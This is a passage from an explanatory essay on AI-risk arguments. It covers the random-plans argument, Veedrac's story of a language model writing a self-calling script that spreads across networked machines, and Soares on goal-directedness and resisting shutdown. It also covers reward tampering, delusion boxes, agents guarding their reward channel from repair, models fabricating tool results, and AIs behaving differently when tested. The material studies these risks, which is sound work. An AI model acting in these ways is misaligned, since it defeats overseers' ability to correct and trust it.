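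4. The plan is a random draw from all writable plans, weighted only by length.
5. The plans of real AI systems will resemble such draws more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.
6. Someone or something carries the plan out.

The premises about where plans come from do more of the work than they seem to. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a successful plan is lethal are the product of two ratios:

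(lethal plans drawn ÷ harmless plans drawn) × (success rate of lethal plans ÷ success rate of harmless plans)

Suppose lethal plans succeed a thousand times as often as harmless ones because they seize more resources. If the source of the plans produces both kinds equally often, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a successful plan is lethal. If it produces harmless plans a million times as often, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a successful plan is harmless. Convergent instrumental strategies can be equally useful in both cases.

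Bensinger's weighting by length favours lethal plans if harmless ones take longer to write. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that they do in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation about the 2021 dialogue. He says that it takes few bits to specify how to pursue a goal effectively, but a great many to specify human values. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, the complexity Yudkowsky described in wishes makes harmless plans less likely. A plan that needs 100 more bits to protect what people value would be about 10³⁰ times less likely than one that leaves them out.

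But a plan need not describe human values to spare people; it might spare them by staying inside one laboratory. Bensinger would have to answer that such modest plans almost never achieve a goal as hard as brain emulation, so his argument would again depend on the difficulty of the goal. One commenter on his essay saw no reason why most plans should be lethal if the only condition is that they succeed.

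### Plans from a model trained on human text

A language model learns to predict human writing, so it mostly produces plans like the ones people write, rather than drawing plans according to their length in a formal language. If asked how to emulate a brain, it will probably begin with microscopes and grant applications. Plans produced this way tend to be harmless, at least before anyone selects among them for success.

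Bensinger anticipated this reply. He argued that a system does not have to be human to model humans, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. Training a system to imitate people might produce something alien that is good at imitation. He also thought it unclear whether systems like GPT could ever achieve something like brain emulation. In a footnote, he conceded that neither random plans nor the plans of brilliant humans are a particularly good model of machine learning. His underlying point was that people's plans are usually safe because they are weak or because human brains produced them, whereas AI systems lack the shared features of human psychology and he did not expect them to stay weak.

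The researcher Quintin Pope objected to his picture of training. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts a network in small steps, and Pope denied that this resembles picking at random from all networks that do well on the training data. He argued that the data strongly shape which network emerges, so training on human text should pass on at least some human habits of thought. He added that evolution is also a search, and the plans of the humans it produced don't look like random draws, which makes them a counterexample to the idea that multi-level searches tend to produce random-looking plans.

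Another commenter replied that training might still be a random draw with a different weighting. Pope answered that one can describe any training process that way. Anyone arguing for disaster should therefore state which weighting they assume and how it differs from human learning. The commenter then suggested a narrower argument, that human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture. Artificial networks will lack some of these features, so their plans will differ from ours more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This argument is easier to defend than a random draw from all writable plans, but it doesn't establish whether the difference would be large enough to make most successful plans lethal.

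Pope's objection is strongest for tasks that people already do, because human text is full of successful and harmless plans for them. It is weaker for goals that nobody has reached. If only one human-like plan in a trillion would work, requiring success rules out nearly all of them, and the plans that remain may not look much like the rest. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks can also move it steadily away from the human text it began with. Language models are therefore evidence against the claim that AI plans resemble random ones, but that evidence is weakest for the unreached goals that worry Bensinger most.

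Another gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how hard a task must be before the danger appears. In a comment on Wentworth's conversation, Ngo applied the argument to a series of tasks. It clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, since chess programs do that safely. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but he was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. Tasks such as founding a billion-dollar company and solving the alignment problem fell in between. The argument is worded the same way for every task, so it cannot show where safe tasks end.

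One reply was that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it involves the outside world, which would separate mathematics from business. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter argued that even chess is unsafe, because an arbitrarily powerful optimiser told only to win might drug its opponent. Ngo accepted that such an optimiser would be dangerous, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, which might be far less powerful.

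### Writing a plan and carrying it out

A plan can be dangerous in itself, regardless of what produced it. A recipe for a poison works equally well whether a murderer, a novelist or a random-text generator wrote it. But the source affects how likely such a recipe is to appear and how likely someone is to use it.

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked why it would be safer than a system that carries out its own plans. If a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the superintelligence emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a human copies it out and sends it.

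Ngo then proposed a planner that solves problems about imaginary situations and does not try to change the one it is in. Yudkowsky agreed that this difference would be real and might make the system noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce such a planner. He also argued that if someone described the real world to it as its imaginary situation, it would produce dangerous plans without any internal change or new "caring". He thought the danger came from "the structure of planning".

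The alignment researcher Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested that some readers would still see a difference between a system that describes plans and one that executes them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the first is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the second.

Ngo suggested that designers could make a planner safer by allowing it only short, general plans, or by training it to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. A short plan would not help either if finding it required a detailed understanding of everything the plan would affect. Ngo accepted that one has to reason mainly from the task for extremely capable systems, but he was asking about systems only somewhat better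 than people at planning and research, where the way they do the work might still matter.

A reader can refuse to follow a written plan, and this protects people best when the search didn't select the plan for its effect on the reader. If the search rewards plans that people approve, the protection is weaker because a harmful plan that looks harmless will score well. Yudkowsky similarly said that selecting plans for human approval is still a search for a particular outcome in the world, which is people approving the plans.

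The two sides also disagreed about what to emphasise. Bensinger had called it a common misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about "agents". Ngo objected that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him. Another commenter defended Bensinger's emphasis, arguing that seizing resources is useful because of the nature of the problems, whatever is solving them. The two views are compatible, since Ngo was worried about who would pursue dangerous plans and the commenter was explaining why such plans work. To show that the danger does not begin with an agent, someone would need an example of a system with no goals producing a dangerous plan.

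### A better way to get paperclips

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac gave such an example in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). In the story, someone has built a very capable language model and has good reasons to think it safe. The model has no wants, because nothing in its training rewarded gathering resources or improving itself. It has no memory, and each pass through its network amounts to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date, where it is running or who is using it, and no preference for acting on the real world over a fictional one.

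The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way. The model answers with a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run. The script works in three steps:

1. It calls the model and asks for a list of ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each idea, it calls the model again and asks for code to put the idea into practice.
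3. It runs that code immediately, without showing it to anyone.

Each call includes a note that states the goal and explains how to call the model again, so the programs the model writes can make further calls.

Veedrac argues that explaining this answer doesn't require a hidden motive. The model had learned that systems like it can write simple programs, and it could estimate that trying many ideas automatically might work better than shopping. It made up a plausible command for calling itself, and only the opening line of its prompt identified it as a language model.

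The owner reads the script, decides not to run it and gets on with the day. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed. The version Veedrac printed would almost certainly have achieved nothing useful, because the variable that stores each idea is misspelled and the second step would send the model a blank. A working version might have placed a dozen orders with Amazon or sent thousands of emails.

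Veedrac's third possibility is much worse. One call to the model identifies poor coordination between the efforts and suggests giving later calls the time remaining. To do this, another call writes a new version of the original script, which later calls can also revise. Some of the programs find commands in the computer's history that give them access to other machines on the local network, and they spread. One branch begins to store its results in a database and prompts the model to summarise and criticise them. It becomes better organised than the other branches and shuts them down.

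The improvement happens in the programs around the model, which keep records, divide up the work and combine thousands of ten-second thoughts into something longer. The model itself gets no smarter. Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean being extremely good at finding answers that work. Optimality is the tiger of the title, and agents are its teeth because they are the most effective tool available.

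### Where the search happens

Veedrac presents the story as largely the same thought experiment as the outcome pump, with one difference. Yudkowsky's pump searches through futures until one meets the condition, and it picks the exploding building because the search selects for a high score. When the owner asks about paperclips, Veedrac's model writes a good answer without having to compare thousands of possible ones.

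The story involves two searches, one before the model's answer and one after it. In the first, gradient descent searched for a network that predicts text well, which put nobody at risk. The resulting model is good at answering questions, and one of its answers is a script. The second search begins when someone runs that script, which tries one idea after another in the real world. Yudkowsky warns about what a powerful search will find, while Veedrac warns about what becomes available to anyone with a source of very good answers.

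If Veedrac is right, keeping search and goals out of such a model is not enough to make it safe. The story continues with an owner who tries to make the model safe by adding restrictions. When the owner forbids the model to call itself, it suggests using a different model. When the owner limits it to advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps to invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. When the owner asks it only to improve ordinary technology, it makes computers so much better that someone else builds a dangerous AI.

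These examples are less persuasive than the script. In each case, Veedrac assumes that the best available answer is catastrophic and that the model is good enough to find it, which is close to what the story is supposed to show. The last example also defines danger very broadly, since anyone who invents a faster computer makes it easier to build AI, whether or not they optimised a flawed metric.

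### Objections to the story

A commenter took the story to imply that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. The commenter called this clearly false under any reasonable definitions and complained that people were growing confident in metaphors without examining what they were based on.

The objection is hard to escape if "optimisation power" and "agency" both describe what a system does. If optimisation power is the ability to bring about unlikely outcomes in many different circumstances, and agency is acting to bring about outcomes, then a system can't have much optimisation power without some agency. But Veedrac's model is very good at answering questions without pursuing any goal of its own from one answer to the next, and the story needs only the weaker claim that such a system is possible.

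Veedrac does not claim that the model is free of goal-directed thinking. The story was partly a response to *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's essay on the 2021 dialogues, which noted that both sides were using "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". Veedrac wanted to separate the two ideas. The model is not much like an agent, but it did work out what the script would do and chose it partly for that reason. Someone who counts this as a small amount of agency could say that the story begins with a weak agent and ends with a strong one.

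A more practical objection is that a human has to run the script. Veedrac raises this too, and admits that the story's ending, in which the owner easily ignores the script, could support the opposite lesson. An intelligent agent that wanted the owner to run it would have made it much harder to ignore, perhaps by hiding what the script did or explaining why it was urgent. So lacking a motive made the model safer, even though it did not stop the model from suggesting something dangerous.

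One could also fairly reply that the script has a goal. Its stated aim is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and it contains a routine for pursuing that aim. Veedrac agrees that the script was an agent from the start. This partly supports the view that danger requires an agent, because nothing harmful happens in the story until one exists. But according to the story, the agent need not come from another agent or from a wish to create one.

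Whether the script cares about paperclips is harder to settle. Every call includes the goal, and the later calls write their code because of it, so the system as a whole has something like a motive even though the model does not. In the behavioural sense, the script cares very little at first, because when an idea fails it moves on to the next without trying to fix the problem.

The script doesn't measure its stated metric either, so at the start nothing favours the programs that produce the most paperclips. The swarm that Veedrac describes as "ruthlessly optimising on a function of paperclips" would need to add a way to tell which branches were doing well. The catastrophe depends on this step. Without it, running the script would probably cause a mess and a large bill. A good enough model might generate such a method, but the story assumes that this happens.

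### Language models in loops

The set-up was unusual when Veedrac described it but is now routine. Companies sell coding assistants in which a program sends a task to a language model, runs the commands it returns, sends back the results and repeats this until the task is finished. Many can start more copies of the model to handle parts of the task. The program also supplies much of what Veedrac's model lacked, such as the date, a description of the available tools and files for keeping notes.

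This weakens the objection that a human must run the script. Users often approve whole classes of commands in advance, because checking every one would remove much of the benefit. Soares's distinction between describing a plan and executing it still holds, but in these products the "line of outer shell command" Yudkowsky mentioned is there from the start.

Most of these loops do ordinary work and then stop, so calling a capable model repeatedly does not by itself produce the runaway swarm in the story. Some agents have gone well beyond their assigned tasks, but they can't clearly test Veedrac's claim because they may have been trained differently from the model he described. His model had hardly any training on its own earlier outputs, while developers now train many models to complete long tasks with tools and reward them for succeeding. If such a model does something dangerous, the cause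 might be the far-reaching effects of a very good answer, as Veedrac argued, or a motive the model acquired in training.

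## The machine asked for a cancer cure

Veedrac's language model had no goals, and the danger arose only when someone ran its script. Nate Soares doubts that an AI without goals can do the hardest jobs. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023, posted as So8res), he observes that people are trying to build AIs that can steer the world to a very narrow result over a long time and despite many surprises. His example of such a result is a piece of paper with a cancer cure printed on it. He expects any AI that can do this to "care about outcomes", in the behavioural sense of steering towards them despite obstacles.

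### Why a long job needs steering

A month later, Soares explained his reasoning in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people were asking when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds, since language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares answered that the same models were bad at long jobs, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

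A search for a cancer cure will meet problems that nobody can foresee, such as a promising compound that turns out to be toxic or a false theory that has guided a year of work. To finish, a system has to notice each problem, find a way round it and return to the same aim, and from the outside that looks like wanting something. Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

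Soares argued in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the essay, that an AI can't avoid all this by writing out a complete plan at the start for others to follow, because the plan would be too big. Thirty experiments with ten possible results each can unfold in 10³⁰ ways. After a surprising result, the right next step is often to rethink the whole subject, so the plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur. Even a chess program can't print all its moves before the game. An AI that only gives advice must therefore give up, recommend running some other system that reacts to events, or advise at every step. In the last two cases, a system is still steering, and people need to make that system safe.

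Soares admits that his argument is vague and that the point strikes him as almost a tautology. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. He worries that a system which is very good at getting round obstacles will also get round people who try to shut it down. The outcome pump also defeated its user's attempt to stop it, but the pump was imaginary and could reset time, whereas companies are deliberately trying to build the ability Soares describes.

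### Caring about something other than the metric

Soares asserts that a capable system will care about some outcome, but denies that it will care about the metric its developers trained it on.

Suppose a company trains an AI on medical research and rewards it whenever a panel of experts approves the treatment it proposes. The target is a treatment that works, and the metric is the panel's approval. Training searches for a network that wins approval, and the resulting AI searches for treatments. Soares expects such an AI to care about "a tangled web of correlates", things that happened to go with high reward during training, rather than the target or the metric. The correlates might include elegant molecules or experiments that finish quickly.

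His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go along with having descendants. Then people invented birth control, which let them pursue these wants without having children. These wants can also be oddly specific. For example, people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

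If Soares is right, the danger is harder to predict than that of a system that exploits its metric. Developers who knew that their AI cared about the panel's approval could at least predict that it would try to fool the panel. An AI that cared about correlates of that approval might score well for years, and then pursue something nobody had thought of when it could get more of what it cared about in another way. A better panel would not necessarily prevent this.

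One commenter objected that evolution is the wrong comparison because it gave people a taste for ice cream only indirectly, by building brains that learn from reward. People come to like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. Training an AI would then be more like one person's lifetime of learning, in which people often come to want what rewarded them. Another commenter replied that the comparison only has to show that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. That reply defends the possibility of a mismatch, but Soares says a mismatch is very likely, and he needs evidence about how training works to support that claim.

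Another commenter described a training accident that shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The commenter was training a language model to write text that a second model would approve by answering "yes" to questions about it. The second model was more likely to answer "yes" when the text itself contained the word "yes". The first model became more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and finally wrote only "yes". As with the circling boat in CoastRunners, we can't tell from the output whether the model represented its reward, was drawn to that one word or had picked up a habit.

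### Good advice without ambition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the first claim in a comment on the essay. He agreed that more powerful AIs are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. A system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most of something without wanting it. If the user asks about something else a minute later, it may answer just as well. Language models connected to tools already suggest ways round obstacles and often reach the goal. If that counts as wanting, the user can change what the model wants by typing a different request. Arguments for catastrophe depend on an AI whose wants people can't control or test, and Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning of "want" to the other.

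Another commenter described how an AI might do a long job without any long-term aim. A person reviews its work every hour for six months and rates each hour by how much it seems to help with the final goal. The AI may aim no further than the next rating, like an employee who does today's work while a manager plans the year. The commenter did not say how much less effective this would make the AI. The rating is also a new metric, so the AI may learn to do what looks useful to the reviewer.

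A defender of Soares replied that the essay's title mentions only "wanting", not hidden or uncontrollable wanting. The defender said people should first agree that such systems want things, and then argue about whether anyone can see and redirect those wants. This makes the first claim easier to accept but much less alarming. In the arrangement with hourly reviews, the system that steers towards a cure for six months includes a person who can change the goal or stop. Soares's argument shows that a long job needs steering somewhere, but not that the steering must happen in a part of the system that people can't redirect.

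Christiano also had a rival view of the second claim. He thought that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want the reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it.

### How to measure caring

A sceptical commenter offered to bet that AIs would soon write good novels while remaining about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, but didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that defining it was almost the whole disagreement.

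The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is right to attribute desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Someone who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats a system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if its beliefs were true. A chess player, for example, predicts a program's moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits.

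The obvious way to make this exact is to say that a system has goals if it maximises a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for its worth. Mathematical results called coherence theorems seem to support this definition. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. A trader can repeat these swaps until that person runs out of money. Roughly, under these theorems, anyone who avoids all such traps acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Some theorists concluded that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals.

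The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can assign 1 to every history in which the system does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches then maximises its utility perfectly. So the claim that an advanced AI will maximise a utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

This defeats the argument from coherence alone, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on those theorems. He describes a system that reaches the same result from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The twitching robot can't do this, because if someone ties it down, it can't free itself to twitch again. But anyone who wants to measure goals by prediction still needs a way to exclude the robot's empty goal.

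In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer one answer, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a room were changed so that the left door led to the food instead of the right one, a hungry mouse that knew about the change would switch doors. The twitching robot would keep twitching whatever its movements did. To apply this definition, a researcher must consider how the system would behave if the world were different, as well as how it behaves in the world as it is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that the definition also gives only a yes or a no.

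MacDermott and colleagues wanted a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Take a system with policy π and a utility function U that it might be pursuing. For each level of success at U, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. These model policies assume nothing about the system except how well it pursues U. Then find the one that best predicts what the system does, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

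MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here m is a model policy, m(a | s) is the probability it gives to the system's action a in situation s, and k is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The calculation has three steps:

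1. Each model policy runs towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β is how consistently it pursues cheese. The best match is β = log 2, which gives 0.8.
2. On average, the log of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½ = −0.69.
3. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chose its direction at random would score 0. The score measures the evidence that a mouse isn't choosing at random. Over ten runs, the first mouse's choices are typically about seven times as likely if it is after cheese as they are by chance. For the mouse that always runs towards the cheese, they are 1,024 times as likely. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because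 that pattern is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues deal with Shah's problem by letting researchers choose what the utility function can depend on and by excluding the system's own actions. If U could reward the actions themselves, any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. For the same reason, it would mean little to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. But if a system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. Soares predicts this kind of system, one that cares about correlates its developers haven't imagined.

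### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when someone gives them a goal. A weak model that tries hard may do no better than a strong one that slacks off, so they adjusted for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

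Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of wooden blocks. One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about 10%. To find out what the model was capable of, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. Then they simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones average 17 cm and the model's real ones average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then one half, because it gained 1 cm over random towers when it was capable of gaining 2 cm.

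Most of the models scored below 1, although no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

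These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. The test also covers only the goal in the request. A model that stops measuring early may not be pursuing any goal very hard, or it may be pursuing a different one, such as finishing quickly, which its developers may have trained it to do. A low score therefore doesn't count against Soares's prediction that AIs will care about things nobody asked for.

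Some indirect evidence supports his link between long tasks and persistence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. In preliminary results, scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation can't show that adaptability makes long tasks possible.

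A later experiment also looked inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

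Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal they had given it. If so, the key is a small, harmless example of the kind of correlate Soares describes. But the model was only weakly drawn to keys, and nobody tested whether it would work round an obstacle to get one.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. So an agent can fail because it is mistaken about where things are, and an observer who saw only the failures could wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying. However, the researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by altering this internal activity, so they haven't established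 that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

### What behaviour leaves open

Soares also claimed that if researchers could see how present-day language models work, they would find nothing close to caring about the target in a way that would turn out well if someone scaled up the model's "optimization power". A commenter called this incoherent because nobody can turn up the power of a finished network. Developers can only scale up the training, using a bigger network, more data or better graders, and each of these might produce a system with different aims. The commenter concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether current models care about the target in this sense, but accepted that there are probably other sensible ways to define what it means for them to care.

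This objection doesn't rule out the ordinary behavioural sense, because a researcher can put obstacles in front of an existing model and see what it does. But the result describes only that model. Soares is afraid of more capable systems, and the commenter is right that what those systems will care about depends on how people build them.

Even a perfect record of behaviour may not reveal the motive. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to reach any one of several goal squares on a grid. The best agents went to the nearest one, so a utility function that valued only the nearest goal squares predicted their moves better than the reward they were maximising. They also proved that a system that can affect one thing only through another will appear at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. For example, an AI that can help cancer patients only through what it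 prints on a page will appear at least as goal-directed towards what it prints as towards helping the patients.

Suppose three AIs each print a real cure after overcoming the same setbacks. One is trying to make patients healthy, another wants the expert panel's approval, and the third wants to produce elegant molecules. All three care, in the behavioural sense, about getting the page printed, and an operator who interrupts any of them halfway may face the same resistance. This makes their ability to get round obstacles a safety problem, whatever their motives.

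But they would behave differently if a fake cure were easier to produce and certain to fool the panel. The AI that wants approval would print the fake, while the one that wants healthy patients would keep working on a real cure. Developers could use such a choice as a test, as long as the AI didn't realise it was being tested. If it did, it might print the real cure whatever its motive, to keep the chance of getting what it wants later.

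## The agent that can change its own reward signal

We can't tell from a finished cancer cure whether the AI that produced it was after healthy patients or the panel's approval. Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents, avoid this problem by writing the motive into the agent's definition. Their agents use a model of the world to predict what each plan would lead to, score each prediction, and follow the plan with the highest score. Such an agent cares about whatever the score depends on. This is an exact version of caring in the motivational sense, because the score is by definition the reason for the agent's choice.

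Suppose a company builds an agent to make diamonds. A camera watches the vault, and a program counts the diamonds in the image and sends the count to the agent. The target is diamonds in the vault. The metric is the count that arrives, which we can call the *reading*. The agent has three plans:

- Plan A makes 10 diamonds, so the reading is 10.
- Plan B makes no diamonds but changes the program so that it sends a reading of 1,000.
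- Plan C makes no diamonds but puts a picture of 1,000 diamonds in front of the camera.

### Three agents with the same beliefs

Three agents can be identical except in what they add up when they compare plans. In the formulas, p is a plan, Σ sums over future times t, and E averages over the futures the agent thinks might follow.

- The *reading agent* maximises E[ Σ rₜ | p ], where rₜ is the reading at time t.
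- The *observation agent* maximises E[ Σ u(o₁, …, oₜ) | p ], where u is a fixed function of what its sensors have delivered. Here, u counts the diamonds in the latest camera image.
- The *world agent* maximises E[ Σ U₀(sₜ) | p ], where sₜ is the predicted state of the world and U₀ is the utility function the agent has now. Here, U₀ counts the diamonds in the vault.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
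|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diamonds in the image | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Diamonds in the vault | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reading agent picks B. Plan C would give the same reading, but we can suppose that printing the picture takes a little longer. The observation agent picks C, because B leaves the camera pointing at an empty vault. The world agent picks A.

None of the three agents is mistaken about anything. The reading agent correctly predicts that plan B will leave the vault empty, but the vault doesn't affect its total. All three search the same plans equally well, so their results differ only because they evaluate different rows of the table. This supports the view that motives matter, at least for agents that can tamper with their reward signal.

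The standard example of a reading agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced its past observations in response to its past actions, and treats each program as a possible account of the world. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest average reward under these weights, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. No computer could carry out this calculation, but AIXI shows what an agent would do if it could learn and plan almost without limit. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, notes that Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

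### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) made that argument more formal in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave AIXI-like agents a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that can replace any observation with one the agent chooses.

Suppose a reading agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects honest work to earn an average reward of r, where the maximum is 1. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P, because it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most P·r + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Trying the box must therefore be better once

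P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. It can become that sure by exploring.

An observation agent may try the box at a much lower P. Ring and Orseau's version has a goal that it can reach only once, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the agent could fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to actually reach the goal, it will try the box once P is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. It also does itself more damage, because it has to replace its view of the world with a false one, while the reading agent can overwrite its reward and let all other information through.

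Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that tries to predict its next observation. This agent uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible avoids relying on the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum can still gain by making that reward last, because it adds up rewards over time. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone will notice the tampering and repair the reward channel, the agent can expect about 100 days of full reward. If it can reduce that chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000 days, so the most useful thing it can now do is keep people away from the channel.

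Ring and Orseau reached a similar result by letting the world rewrite the agent's code. In their example, the only possible replacement is a simpleton program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to zero. As long as the original code is intact, the agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so maximising reward also means preserving the code.

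### Judging the future by present standards

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that a reading agent will work against every safeguard its designers put on the reward channel, but that a different kind of agent does not have this problem. Daniel Dewey described this other kind in 2011 and called it an *observation-utility maximiser*. It contains its utility function and uses it to evaluate the futures it predicts, instead of predicting what number a device will deliver.

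Suppose this agent considers changing its utility function to one that returns 1,000 whatever happens. It predicts that it would then make no diamonds. Its current function scores that future at zero, so it leaves the function alone. The agent could still carry out Plan B, but it no longer has a reason to.

But if the present function looks only at camera images, the agent will still choose plan C. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to deal with this. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the hidden states in that model. With h for the history so far, z for a possible sequence of hidden states and q for the learned model, the utility is

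u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The agent considers each possible state of the world and weights its value by that state's probability, given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent remembers putting a picture in front of the camera, the image of 1,000 diamonds no longer makes a full vault more probable.

Hibbard gives an everyday comparison. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their well-being, and he judges it from his mental model instead of from what he currently sees. When a film shows him things that aren't happening, he updates his ideas about a make-believe world, not the real one.

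In one of his worked examples, an agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value of a switch. The switch is reset at random every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. If the agent watches the switch, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it takes over its own sensors, it can show itself anything, but it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason not to tamper with its sensors.

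This reason has limits. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. He showed that two example agents avoid self-delusion but did not prove this for a broad class of agents. His proof that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function assumes that the world cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when this is a strict improvement.

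### Protecting the wrong goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of tampering in our example. An agent tampers with the *reward function* if it interferes with the program that turns information into reward, as in plan B. It tampers with the *input* if it gives that program false information, as in plan C. The paper studies both in small grid worlds where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

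In the first world, the designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects it. There are also two tiles that the agent can step on to change the rewards for rocks and diamonds directly. What happens depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that maximises future readings sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.
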